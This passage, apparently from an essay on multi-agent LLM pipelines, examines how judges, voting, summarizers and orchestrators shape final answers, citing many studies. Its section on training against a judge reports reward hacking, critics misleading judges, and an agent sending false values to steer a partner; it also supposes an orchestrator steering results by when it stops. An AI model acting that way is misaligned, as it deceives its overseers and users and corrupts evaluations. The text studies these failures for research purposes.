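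The original figures are too favorable to the judge, because the three models that picked the winners also compared them with the single answer. If those models favor a certain style, an answer in that style benefits twice. Maryanskyy and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with models that had taken no part in the selection. The gaps between conditions shrank by 53–67%, which the paper mistakenly reports as the drop in win rates. For example, the gap between the judged diverse team and the three copies fell by 63%, from 0.298 to 0.111, while the diverse team's own win rate fell by about a quarter.

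The independent figures may understate the judge's advantage, because Gemini 2.0 Flash called 77% of its comparisons ties and GLM-5 called 50% ties, which pulls every win rate towards 0.5. The table leaves out a third independent judge that called nearly everything a tie. The conditions ranked in almost the same order in both sets of figures, so the evidence that the judge has an advantage is stronger than the evidence for how large it is.

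In the synthesis comparison, Claude Sonnet wrote the blended answers, while the single answer came from Claude Opus, which ranks above it in Anthropic's range. Some of the 0.179 may therefore reflect the difference between the models rather than any loss from blending.

The vote may have done badly simply because the agents voted for their own answers. If each of three agents votes for its own candidate, the result is a three-way tie and the program picks at random. Liu, Xu and colleagues report in *Mitigating Judgment Preference Bias in Large Language Models through Group-Based Polling* that models acting as judges tend to favor their own answers.

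### What judges favor, and whether a panel helps

Judges can also favor an answer for its length or its position in the list. A developer can shuffle the candidates, as Maryanskyy and colleagues did, so that position bias becomes random error instead of consistently favoring one agent. Shuffling doesn't correct for length bias, so if agent C always writes the longest report, a judge biased towards long reports will favor C in any order.

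Some judges approve too many invalid outputs. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, a research center at the National University of Singapore, describes a panel of 14 judges that checked whether outputs were valid. The panel's largest error was 14.8% under majority voting, but 2.8% when any four judges could reject an output. The four-judge rule works because the judges shared a bias towards approval, and it would make a panel of overly strict judges worse.

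*Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a pair of judges with opposite biases, one strict and one lenient. The two scored 600 Korean essays and 700 English summaries from 1 to 5, read each other's scores and reasons over several rounds, and revised their own. The final score was the average of the two. Song and colleagues ran the test with six models and compared the results with human ratings.

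A single judge matched the humans better than the debating pair did. Its typical error (the root mean square) was 0.644 points on the essays, against 0.935 for the pair, and 0.682 on the summaries, against 0.813. The single judge also came closer to the humans' ranking of the texts.

The averages show why the pair did worse. Human raters gave the essays an average of 3.49. Working alone, the strict judge averaged 2.73 and the lenient judge about 3.57, for a midpoint of about 3.15. After the debate, the average was 2.90. The strict judge had pulled the lenient one towards its own view, which a developer could not have seen from the formula alone because it gave both judges equal weight.

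Most of the trouble came from the roles rather than the debate. Two judges with the same neutral instructions had an error of 0.733 on the essays and 0.687 on the summaries, and the summary error was almost as low as a single judge's. For the largest Qwen model, the neutral pair did better than the single judge on both tasks. The result may not carry over to a strong model that picks one of three reports, because most of the six models were fairly small and scoring an essay isn't the same as choosing between answers.

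Other roles can shift a panel too. In *Belief in Authority*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues found that agents presented as experts influenced a panel's discussion more than agents whose authority came from a formal position.

The evidence for panels in general is mixed. In Ji (2026), *More Debate, Same Evidence*, three agents running on the same model checked facts on six tests, and their accuracy ranged from 8.5 points above a single agent's to 4.4 points below. The single agent used a different variant of the model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the panel. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that most ways of combining several AI judges brought no significant gain, and that seven judges were no more reliably right than three. Judges that share gaps in knowledge often make the same mistakes, and voting can't correct those.

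### Predicted votes in the Habermas Machine

A system can also choose by predicting how people would vote. The Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind presented in 2024, helps a group of people with different political views find a statement they can accept. Each person writes an opinion on a question. A language model drafts several candidate statements, and a second model predicts how each person would rank them. A voting rule then combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The participants can criticize the winning statement, and the system uses their criticisms to draft new candidates and choose again.

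The voting rule, the Schulze method, always picks the candidate that beats every other one in direct comparisons, if there is one. With the seven rankings of the bridges, it would pick Mill.

This gives the prediction model a good deal of power, even when the voting rule treats everyone equally. Suppose the seven rankings belonged to people, and the model wrongly predicted that one of East's two supporters would put North first. North would beat both Mill and East by 4 to 3, and the system would choose it, although four of the seven people actually put North last.

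In the original experiments, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. That comparison covers the whole system, so it doesn't separate the effect of the simulated election from that of the model that drafted the statements. Participants can also criticize the result before the final statement if the model misjudged their views, which a user who receives only the winning answer can't do.

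## Writing the final answer from other agents' work

A summarizer has more freedom than any other last step, because it writes its own answer instead of returning one of the candidate answers. Users are unlikely to notice what it changed.

### How three reports become one text

In the county's pipeline, the last model receives the official's question, an instruction to combine the reports, and the reports from agents A, B and C, usually one after another. It then writes an entirely new text, and nothing in the process links sentences in the answer to sentences in the reports. Scope rules limit conferees who write a third bill, but the model may be limited only by its prompt.

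Suppose the engineer in C's report wants the county to replace the corroded bearings before winter. The last model can leave out this request. It can also reword it as "some bearings may need attention", which turns an urgent repair into a possible one. Or it can add a claim that no agent made, such as that bearing repairs can usually wait a year, which it may have learned in training.

The official sees one fluent text and can't tell which of these things happened. With selection, a program can check whether the final answer exactly matches one of the candidates, as it should. That check doesn't work for synthesis, where the answer should differ from all of them.

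Common automatic scores for summaries don't solve the problem. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, illustrate this with an invented debate in which three people discuss spending money on doughnuts. On one widely used similarity measure, a summary that left out one speaker scored 0.71, while an accurate paraphrase scored 0.62.

The last model might drop the engineer's letter because of compression, since it has to fit three long reports into 100 words. It might also drop the letter because of a preference for official records over letters. The official gets the same text in both cases, but a longer answer would fix the omission only if compression caused it.

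### Mixture-of-Agents and Self-MoA

Much of the debate about synthesis goes back to *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). In this system, six models answer a question separately. In the next layer, each model reads all six answers and writes a new one. After one or more such rounds, a single aggregator writes the final answer. The aggregator's prompt includes a warning that some of the answers may be biased or wrong and an instruction not to simply replicate them.

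Wang and colleagues tested the system on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions. An evaluator based on GPT-4 compares each answer with one from an earlier GPT-4 model, and the score is a win rate adjusted for length. Six open-weight models working together scored 65.1%, against 57.5% for GPT-4o, the best single model at the time. The system also did clearly better when the aggregator synthesized the answers than when it only picked one. Maryanskyy and colleagues later found the opposite on their 42 tasks.

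The most useful results about power come from a two-layer version in which Wang and colleagues changed one role at a time. The first column below shows results for different aggregators, with the same six models writing the drafts. The second shows results for different draft-writing models, with Qwen1.5-110B as the aggregator.

| Model | Score as aggregator | Score as supplier of drafts |
|---|---|---|
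| Qwen1.5-110B | 61.3% | 56.7% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 59.3% | 53.3% |
| WizardLM 8x22B | 52.9% | 63.8% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 48.4% | 54.8% |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 45.0% | 60.6% |
| dbrx | 41.5% | 55.1% |

Changing the aggregator moved the score by almost 20 points, while changing the drafts moved it by about 10, so the last model had more effect on the quality of the answer. A model that answers well alone doesn't necessarily combine drafts well. WizardLM scored highest of the six models alone, at 51.3%, but gained less than 2 points from reading everyone's drafts. Qwen1.5-110B rose from 43.9% alone to 61.3% with the drafts.

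But these scores measure how much an evaluator liked the text, not whether an aggregator moved the content towards its own views (pull). Wang and colleagues did find that the final answers shared more wording with the better drafts than with the worse ones, which suggests that the aggregator was using the drafts.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, asked whether using different models helped at all. Their alternative, Self-MoA, gives the aggregator several answers sampled from the single best model. With six answers from WizardLM and the same aggregator as before, Self-MoA scored 65.7%, compared with 59.1% for the six different models.

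Wang and colleagues had made a similar comparison and found the opposite. Answers from six different models scored 61.3%, while six answers from a single model scored 56.7%. Li and colleagues suspected that the single model had been a poor choice, and the table supports this. The 56.7% matches the score for drafts from Qwen1.5-110B, while drafts from WizardLM alone scored 63.8%, higher than the mixture.

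Li and colleagues then took three small models, each strong in one subject, and tried 13 mixtures of them. A general-purpose model aggregated the drafts in all 13.

| Drafts and aggregator | General knowledge | Code reasoning | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model, no aggregator | 66.2 | 49.5 | 69.6 |
| Best of the 13 mixtures | 68.9 | 47.0 | 67.6 |
| Drafts from the best model, general aggregator | 69.0 | 50.8 | 68.4 |
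| Drafts from the best model, which also aggregates | 69.0 | 52.6 | 69.8 |

In code and mathematics, even the best mixture did worse than the specialist working alone. When the general model combined the mathematics specialist's drafts, the result was slightly worse than the specialist's own answers, but the loss disappeared when the specialist combined them. Across more than 200 experiments, Li and colleagues found that better drafts and more varied drafts both improved the result, which was more sensitive to quality than to variety.

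This is a good argument against adding weak models for the sake of variety. It is less convincing for the bridge case, because every model in these tests sees only the same question, so the drafts differ in quality and style but not in evidence. Six copies of agent A would write six good reports on the inspection records and all leave out the letter. Self-MoA also requires the developer to know in advance which model is best for the task.

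### What a summary can't contain

A summary can't carry more information about the right answer than the material behind it. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality, and Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply it to messages between agents. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything that one agent would have in front of it, and *M* the messages that a pipeline makes from *C*. Then

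*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I*(*Y*; *C*) is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing *C* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. The reasoning is simple. Someone who has *C* can always write the message *M* for herself and then do whatever a reader of *M* would do, so she can't be at a disadvantage.

For example, suppose the county needs either $5 million or $9 million, with equal probability, and it needs $9 million exactly when the records contain an engineer's letter. That is one bit of uncertainty, and anyone who reads the records can remove all of it. Suppose a summarizer mentions the letter only half the time when there is one. If the summary mentions the letter, the reader knows the answer is $9 million. If it doesn't, the reader should guess $5 million, but there is still a one-in-three chance that the county needs $9 million. The summary carries about 0.31 bits, and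 even a reader who always makes the best guess will be wrong a quarter of the time.

It's tempting to conclude that a pipeline can never beat its best-informed agent, but that doesn't follow. The last model has knowledge of its own, *K*, from training or from tools, which Tran and Kiela's proof leaves out. It may know that bridges of this design often have corroded bearings. The summary and *K* together can then tell it more about *Y* than the records alone would. What does survive is a weaker claim:

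*I*(*Y*; *C*, *K*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*, *K*).

A final model that used its input perfectly would do at least as well with the full records as with the summary.

Tran and Kiela allow for the fact that real models don't make perfect use of what they read. They compared a single agent with several pipelines on questions that require linking several facts. In the main pipeline, a planner splits up the question, workers solve the steps in order, and an aggregator writes the answer. With a budget of 1,000 reasoning tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% across models and tests, and this pipeline averaged 37.9%. But when they replaced 70% of the tokens in the context with random ones, the pipeline did better. Breaking up a badly corrupted text can make it easier to use, even though doing so adds no information.

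The size of the token budget also matters. At 10,000 tokens, the main pipeline still scored lower than the single agent, but a pipeline in which agents debated and another in which they had different roles came within a point of the single agent's score.

The inequality also takes *C* as given, so a developer can't use it to determine whether one agent would have found the engineer's letter. Finding more material is often the reason for using several agents.

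Tran and Kiela looked at where correct answers were lost. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent solved 124 questions that the main pipeline got wrong. In 23 of these, the correct answer appeared somewhere in the pipeline's reasoning but not in its final answer. In most of the others it never appeared, so the last step had no correct answer to select. The single agent also dropped correct answers, in 9 of the 72 questions that only the pipeline solved. A system can therefore lose a correct answer at the end even without a separate aggregator, though having one may make this more common.

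Compression should become a bigger problem as systems grow. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) cites a reported maximum of 300 sub-agents for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 model. If each sub-agent returned 500 words, the orchestrator would have to turn 150,000 words into one answer.

### Whose opinions a summary leaves out

Opinions, unlike estimates, have no right answer that a summary could lose, but a summary can still represent some people's opinions badly. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measures this with a dataset called DeliberationBank. It includes 3,000 opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions about topics such as tipping and refugee policy. Five models summarized these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and rated a summary, including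 on how well it represented their view. The researchers trained a small model on these ratings and used it to score summaries by 18 language models.

To test how well the summaries represented minority views, they collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Every model's summaries represented the people who said yes less well than the others. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was up to 0.08 for a question about tariffs and about 0.02 for one on how AI had changed people's lives. For comparison, the overall scores of the best and worst of the 18 models were only 0.07 apart.

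The gaps of 0.02 and 0.08 are for people who feel they are in a minority, so they don't directly measure what happens to opinions that are rare among those collected. The people who feel this way may overlap very little with the people who hold rare opinions, because someone can hold a common view and believe that hardly anyone shares it.

The gap also isn't obviously unfair. If 50 people out of 1,000 hold a view, a proportionate summary will give it a sentence or less, and those 50 people will find the summary less representative than the others do. Compression could produce a gap like this without any preference against the minority. The scoring model is another weakness, since its scores correlated at only about 0.5 with people's own ratings of how well a summary represented them.

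In *Position*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) cite this work when they warn that summaries often underrepresent minority views. Two of the three also worked on DeliberationBank, so their paper isn't independent confirmation.

Zhu and colleagues also warn that the order of opinions can bias a summary, but their results don't establish a consistent effect. The evidence on order is much better for parliamentary debates. Cunningham and colleagues had five models summarize 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. Another model tried to reconstruct what each speaker had said using only the summary, and the researchers scored the reconstruction against the original speech. A speaker left out of the summary gets a score near zero.

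Cunningham and colleagues compared summaries written in one go with summaries written in stages. In the longer staged version, the model first summarizes each speech under headings such as positions and proposals. It then combines the speeches' summaries under each heading and writes the final summary from the results. The scores below come from putting the first, middle and last places in the speaking order into their regression equations.

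| Model | One go: first, middle, last speaker | In stages: first, middle, last speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46, 0.17, 0.22 | 0.38, 0.26, 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35, 0.18, 0.20 | 0.26, 0.21, 0.20 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50, 0.42, 0.40 | 0.44, 0.47, 0.41 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14, 0.08, 0.19 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09, 0.06, 0.11 | 0.10, 0.09, 0.09 |

When writing in one go, every model except GPT-5 covered speakers in the middle of a debate poorly. For Claude Sonnet 4, working in stages cut the coverage gap between the first and middle speakers from 0.28 to 0.12. Part of this reduction came from covering the first speakers less well, as did most of the reduction for Claude Haiku 4.5. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention had no significant effect on the bias.

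This loss seems to come from how models read long inputs. It depends on when someone spoke, so it isn't a preference about content, and compression alone doesn't explain it, because a short summary could cover every speaker equally briefly. In the county's case, agent B's report could get less coverage in the final answer just because it is the second of three, although three reports are far less to read than a whole debate.

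Political differences are harder to explain this way. After accounting for speaking order, Cunningham and colleagues found that the Claude models covered speakers from left-of-centre parties better than others. Phi-4 did too when it worked in stages. Without stages, it left out so many speakers that a party difference would have been hard to detect. The summaries included less of what the other parties' speakers had said, but mostly didn't misrepresent them.

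This may be a preference of the models. But the analysis didn't hold the content of the speeches constant, so left-of-centre speakers may also have made more points of the kind that summaries tend to keep. Working in stages didn't remove the difference. The summaries also represented speeches less faithfully when the speakers used languages with less text online, and working in stages didn't generally help them either. That gap appeared even when the models read official English translations, so some of the loss may have happened in translation.

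### Losing the expert without an aggregator

A group can also lose its best member's answer before the final step. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, put four models in a team, let them talk for four rounds, and took a majority vote of their final answers, so no single agent wrote the team's answer.

In one task, a team of four agents ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon, and the error was the distance from NASA's own ranking. One agent had the NASA experts' reasoning. Its error was about 15 when it worked alone, but the team's error was about 25, even though the prompt named the expert and told the others to start from its ranking. When all four agents had the expert information, the team's error was only about 16, so the discussion itself added little error. The rest came from combining one expert with three agents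 who knew less.

The transcripts suggest how this happened. In one, the expert refused to move a heating unit up the list because the crew would be on the light side of the moon in temperature-controlled suits. Another agent then proposed eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more did worse, and the gap between team and expert grew as teams got bigger. But the same habit kept the damage small when the researchers gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team.

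Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of stronger models on standard benchmarks, with 100 questions each.

| Test | Best single model | Team | Team told whom to trust | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (expert science) | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
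| Humanity's Last Exam (text only) | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

Teams that didn't know which member was the expert lost 6.3% to 41.1% compared with a perfect selector, which always finds the right member. The paper's headline claim wrongly attributes these losses to teams that did know. By the same measure, teams that knew lost about 24% on Humanity's Last Exam, not 41%.

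The ordinary team was clearly worse than the best single model only in mathematics. With the hint, which named the best agent for each question, it did better than the best single model on four of the five tests, but a developer wouldn't normally know which agent is best. So the moon task is much better evidence of dilution than the benchmarks. Its weakness is that it used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, which are small and old by 2026 standards.

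Dilution can therefore happen without a final aggregator. If the county's three agents discussed the bridges first, C might lower its figure from $9 million to $6 million to accommodate the others. An aggregator that then reported $6 million would be passing on their compromise, but anyone who saw only the agents' figures from before the discussion would think the aggregator had overruled C.

### Preference or compression

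Compression is the simplest explanation for the gap in minority representation, since a short text will nearly always represent a rare view less well than a common one. The neglect of speakers in the middle comes from how the aggregator reads its input, and the experts' own teammates diluted their input. Only the party difference looks much like an aggregator's preference, and even that could come from the speeches. There is good evidence that synthesis loses content and that the choice of aggregator affects the quality of the answer, but the evidence that aggregators steer answers towards their own views is much weaker.

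## How earlier agents and the last agent influence each other

A committee's veto in Congress works mostly because other members foresee it and change their votes. An AI agent can adapt in the same way only if it has information about what the last step will accept and a reason to want its answer accepted. If agent C is instructed to report its best estimate and has no information about the aggregator, it will send $9 million whatever the aggregator prefers.

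An agent could adapt to the judge at the last step in three ways. Its prompt can describe the judge, the judge can respond between rounds so that the agent can revise, or the developer can train the agent on rewards that depend on the judge's verdicts. With training, the agent may adapt to the judge even if it never reads anything about it. The evidence is much better for training than for the other two.

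### Training against a judge

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small language model to win debates about short stories. Two copies of the model defended different answers to a question. Both could read the story, but the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the passages they quoted. The reward for a speech was the judge's final confidence in the speaker's answer.

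This training raised the model's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy also rose by 4 percentage points, although the training did not reward the debaters for this. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story.

The researchers also trained "consultants", which argued to the same judge without an opponent. The judge sided with them more often after training (50% of the time, up from 36%), but it got no better at finding the right answer. The consultants seem to have learned what convinces that particular judge. When GPT-4o judged the same transcripts, the correlation between the two judges' win rates was 0.98 for the debaters but only 0.51 for the consultants.

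The county's agents are more like consultants than debaters, since none of them can answer another's report. But the aggregator sees the reports side by side, which helps. In Arnesen and colleagues' study, the judge was right 68% of the time with one consultant, 75% with two opposing consultants read together, and 77% with a debate.

Longer training against a weak judge can make a model less accurate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The model wrote a solution, the judge voted eight times on whether it was right, and the share of yes votes was the reward. The researchers used the correct answers only to track accuracy. As training went on, rewards kept rising while accuracy fell, because the model was learning to write wrong solutions that the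 judge accepted, which is called reward hacking. This has the same effect as anticipating the judge, but the model doesn't have to reason about the judge.

Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, the same model in a second role, and rewarded it for getting the solution rejected. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the reward was based on the correct answers. Accuracy also no longer dropped after its peak, which is more useful than the higher peak because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

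The critic could exploit the judge too. In early tests, its critiques grew longer and longer, and it won almost every time because the judge favored length. Limiting critiques to 150 words fixed this but also kept the critic from explaining some objections properly. Kenton and colleagues cite similar work by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

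A judge that reasons before it gives a score is harder to exploit, but it can still be exploited. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained models against very small judges and had a much stronger model score the results. Models trained against judges that didn't reason earned very high scores from those judges but very low ones from the stronger model. The decline was less severe with reasoning judges, but it still happened. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) predicts which known flaws in a judge a model will learn to exploit, which may let developers screen judges for some of these weaknesses before training.

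Many pipelines, however, combine existing models that were not trained against the pipeline's final judge. These results apply to them only if that judge has the same weaknesses as the judges used in training. The consultants' correlation of 0.51 suggests that tricks learned on one judge only partly carry over to another.

### Descriptions of the judge and feedback from it

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested whether describing the judge to a model affects which side it chooses to defend. They asked four models for their views on 145 questions without a settled answer, mostly moral dilemmas. Then they told each model that it had to persuade a judge, described a judge likely to hold the opposite view, and asked which side the model wanted to defend. For a question about retribution, for example,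 the judge might be a vindictive person who leaned towards vigilante justice. All four models rarely switched sides when the judge wasn't described, but did so much more often when given a description.

The prompt gave the models the goal of winning. So the experiment shows that models can use a description of the judge, but an agent instructed to give an honest estimate might ignore the description.

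Switching may also have been a bad strategy. The real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had instructions to be objective and didn't play the character described to the models. They persuaded it more often when they argued for what they had said they believed. Agents in a pipeline could likewise adapt to the wrong reviewer if their prompts describe it inaccurately.

Models can also plan around another agent when they know only what it will see. In one experiment in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an agent knew the value of every square on a map and sent the values of certain squares to a second agent, which had to choose a square from that message alone. The first agent was instructed to maximize the team's score, and then its own. Of the 128 values it sent, 72 were false. It most often swapped the two highest values, reporting a 2 as a 1 or a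 1 as a 2, which could steer its partner away from the best squares. The experiment had no version without the individual score for comparison, so some of the false values may have been mistakes.

None of these experiments tests the veto model directly. To do that, an experimenter would tell the agents what the reviewer prefers and what default outcome follows a rejection, then change only the default. If agent C lowered its figure from $9 million when the default became more attractive to the reviewer, that would be the kind of anticipation Shepsle and Weingast describe.

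The evidence on feedback between rounds is thin and indirect. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, ran debates about computer code and logic puzzles. In preliminary tests, letting the judge ask questions between rounds had no significant effect on its accuracy. Dropping the rebuttal rounds made no measurable difference either. Neither test measured whether agents learned from the judge's questions what it doubted and reworded their cases to suit, which could happen without changing the judge's accuracy.

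Debate can help a judge even when the debaters don't tailor their arguments to the judge's beliefs. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the accuracy of human judges rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, though the debaters never learned what the judges believed.

### When the last agent follows someone else

Influence can also run the other way. Another experiment by Huang and colleagues used five agents in a fixed order to choose a treatment for a patient. The first added risk scores to the patient's record. The second applied clinical guidelines and recommended Plan A, the correct one. The third played a strongly biased senior clinician who preferred common diagnoses, distrusted "paper data" and recommended Plan B. The fourth audited the plan for allergies, dosing errors and treatments dangerous for this patient. The fifth, a summarizer, issued the final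 plan.

The researchers ran two versions, ten times each. The only difference was that in one version the prompts for the auditor and the summarizer described the third agent as highly experienced, while also noting that authorities can be wrong. The final plan was A in all ten runs without that description, but the auditor and the summarizer both adopted Plan B in all ten runs with it.

The summarizer had all the formal power, since it could have written "Plan A" in every run and nobody could have overruled it. Yet the third agent's recommendation determined the result. The same recommendation had no effect without the label, so the label mattered just as much. Whoever wrote the two prompts therefore had a large share of the influence too.

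Huang and colleagues call this a deterministic failure, which is too strong for ten runs. If the true failure rate were 75%, ten failures in a row would still happen about 6% of the time. The experiment also changed both prompts at once. The summarizer read the case after the auditor had accepted Plan B, so it may have been following the auditor as much as the label.

A majority can have a similar effect. In a third experiment, a moderator had to choose between two fixes for a faulty phone after hearing from ten agents. When the moderator initially favored the right fix and seven of the ten agents favored the wrong one, it chose the wrong one in all four runs. When it initially favored the wrong fix and seven agents favored the right one, it switched to the right one in three of four runs. A majority vote would probably have given the same answer in seven of these eight runs, so the moderator's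 initial view had very little effect on the outcome.

Judges may defer even without a label or a majority. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of a stronger debating model with a weaker judge. In two pairings, the judge's rate of checking the proposed answer for itself fell by tens of percentage points once a critic had spoken. The judge summarized the critic's objection instead of testing it, and the debate brought no benefit. In the other three, the judge did check the answer, and its score for telling right answers from wrong ones rose by 7 to 16 points.

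People can be swayed too. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that in 121 of 196 trials (62%), judges sided with a debater who used an argument aimed at a known bias. That figure alone doesn't show that the bias persuaded them, because a debater can use such an argument for the right answer.

### The Friedkin-Johnsen model

Friedkin and Johnsen published a model in 1990 of how people in a group change each other's opinions, and it gives a way to put numbers on this kind of influence. Each agent's next opinion is a mixture of its first opinion, its current one and its neighbors' current ones:

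*b*ᵢ(*t*+1) = *γ*ᵢ*s*ᵢ + (1 − *γ*ᵢ)[*α*ᵢ*b*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *α*ᵢ) Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*b*ⱼ(*t*)]

Here *s*ᵢ is agent *i*'s first opinion and *b*ᵢ(*t*) is its opinion after round *t*. In every round, the agent gives weight *γ*ᵢ, its stubbornness, to its first opinion and weight *α*ᵢ to its current one. The value *w*ᵢⱼ is how much it listens to agent *j*, and each agent's *w* values add up to 1.

Suppose agents B and C discuss the bridges. B starts at $5 million with a stubbornness of 0.2. C starts at $9 million with a stubbornness of 0.8, perhaps because it has read the engineer's letter. For simplicity, *α* is 0 for both. B's next figure is then 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × C's current figure, and C's is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × B's current figure.

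| Round | Agent B ($ million) | Agent C ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.00 | 9.00 |
| 1 | 8.20 | 8.20 |
| 2 | 7.56 | 8.84 |
| 3 | 8.07 | 8.71 |
| Where they settle | 8.05 | 8.81 |

If a program now averages the two figures, it returns about $8.43 million. The program gives the two figures equal weight, but the result is six-sevenths of the way from B's first figure to C's, so C has six times as much influence as B. If B writes the final answer and reports its own current view, the county gets a figure of $8.05 million. C's first opinion still has about three-quarters of the weight, even though B controls the text completely.

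In general, the weight of agent *j*'s first opinion in the final answer is

*π*ⱼ = Σᵢ *η*ᵢ*m*ᵢⱼ,

where *m*ᵢⱼ is the weight of *j*'s first opinion in *i*'s settled opinion, and *η*ᵢ is the weight that the last step gives to *i*. Someone who looks only at the last step sees *η* and misses *m*.

*Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (Bause, Niederle et al., 2026) applied the model to groups of five AI agents that discussed multiple-choice questions for five rounds. An agent's opinion was the probability it gave to each answer. The model fitted the discussions closely, with a mean squared error of about 0.002, but the best-fitting values of *γ*, *α* and *w* varied a lot from question to question. Five agents require 25 of these values to be set each time, which makes a close fit easier to get.

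The groups usually reached a consensus, and a few agents had most of the influence over it. The stubborn ones had the most. Confidence was also a strong predictor, particularly an agent's confidence compared with that of the others. (In the model, full consensus is a special case. If B had no stubbornness at all, both agents would settle on C's $9 million.)

Giving confident agents more influence helps accuracy when those agents tend to be right, and Bause and colleagues found that agents closer to the right answer tended to have more influence. But more confident agents don't always prevail. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, when the judges on a panel were similar, a minority with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than a minority with the wrong answer did, even when the judges who were right had reported more confidence.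 In diverse panels, minorities with the wrong answer switched more often.

It also isn't obvious that agents should have equal influence. In *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) treat concentrated influence as a sign of an unhealthy debate. That makes sense for their main cases, where agents represent different groups in politics or city planning, but less sense for the bridges example, where only agent C has read the letter.

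The model also can't fully describe a summarizer, because it can only mix opinions that the agents started with. Its result for the bridges must lie between $5 million and $9 million, but a summarizer can write $12 million.

### The orchestrator sets the tasks and writes the answer

An orchestrator influences a pipeline at both ends. In the model, the tasks it hands out shape the first opinions, *s*, and it sets the final weights, *η*, when it writes the answer. Shepsle and Weingast's committees also acted at both ends, writing the bill and later returning as conferees. But in between, the bill had to pass the floor, where other members could change it.

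Suppose an orchestrator assumes that official records will settle the bridge question. It asks one agent to add up the repair costs in the inspection records and another to look up what similar counties spend. Neither task includes the county's letters, so both agents miss the one from the engineer. Both reports are accurate, and the orchestrator combines them faithfully into an answer of $4 million. A reviewer who compares the answer with the reports will find nothing wrong, because the reports also leave out the engineer's letter.

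The same can happen with an unclear question. Huang and colleagues describe orchestrating agents that focus on turning a request into instructions and overlook an ambiguity in it. If the official's "next year" could mean the calendar year or the budget year, an orchestrator that doesn't notice will build one reading into every task. It will probably read the results the same way, so it is unlikely to catch the ambiguity on its second turn.

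Zhang divides an orchestrator's work into five decisions: when to create another agent, whom to give a task, how to communicate, how to combine the results and when to stop. Most commonly, developers train only the orchestrator on these decisions and leave the other agents unchanged. This reverses the order of adaptation in the veto model, since the orchestrator can learn which of the earlier agents bring it high rewards, but they can't learn to suit it. The orchestrator may then send nearly every task to one agent that is only slightly better than the rest.

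During training, a judge scores the orchestrator's own output. Zhang notes that when a judge scores every message, orchestrators send more messages to collect more reward. So the last agent in a pipeline can adapt to a judge that the user never sees.

Researchers have studied the decision to stop least. In the work surveyed up to May 2026, Zhang found no method that trained it directly. Systems stopped after a fixed number of steps or when an outside check confirmed the answer. An orchestrator free to choose when to stop could keep asking for reports until one agreed with its own estimate. There is no evidence here that orchestrators do this, but it would let one steer the answer without misquoting any report.

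## Measuring how much the last agent decides

Researchers can test how much an agent matters by removing it and seeing whether the system still works. They turn the results into scores in two main ways.

An agent's leave-one-out score is the full team's success rate minus the team's success rate without that agent. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, also takes smaller teams into account. Suppose the agents join one at a time in a random order, and each gets credit for whatever the success rate gains when it joins. An agent's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

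*φ*ᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] · [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

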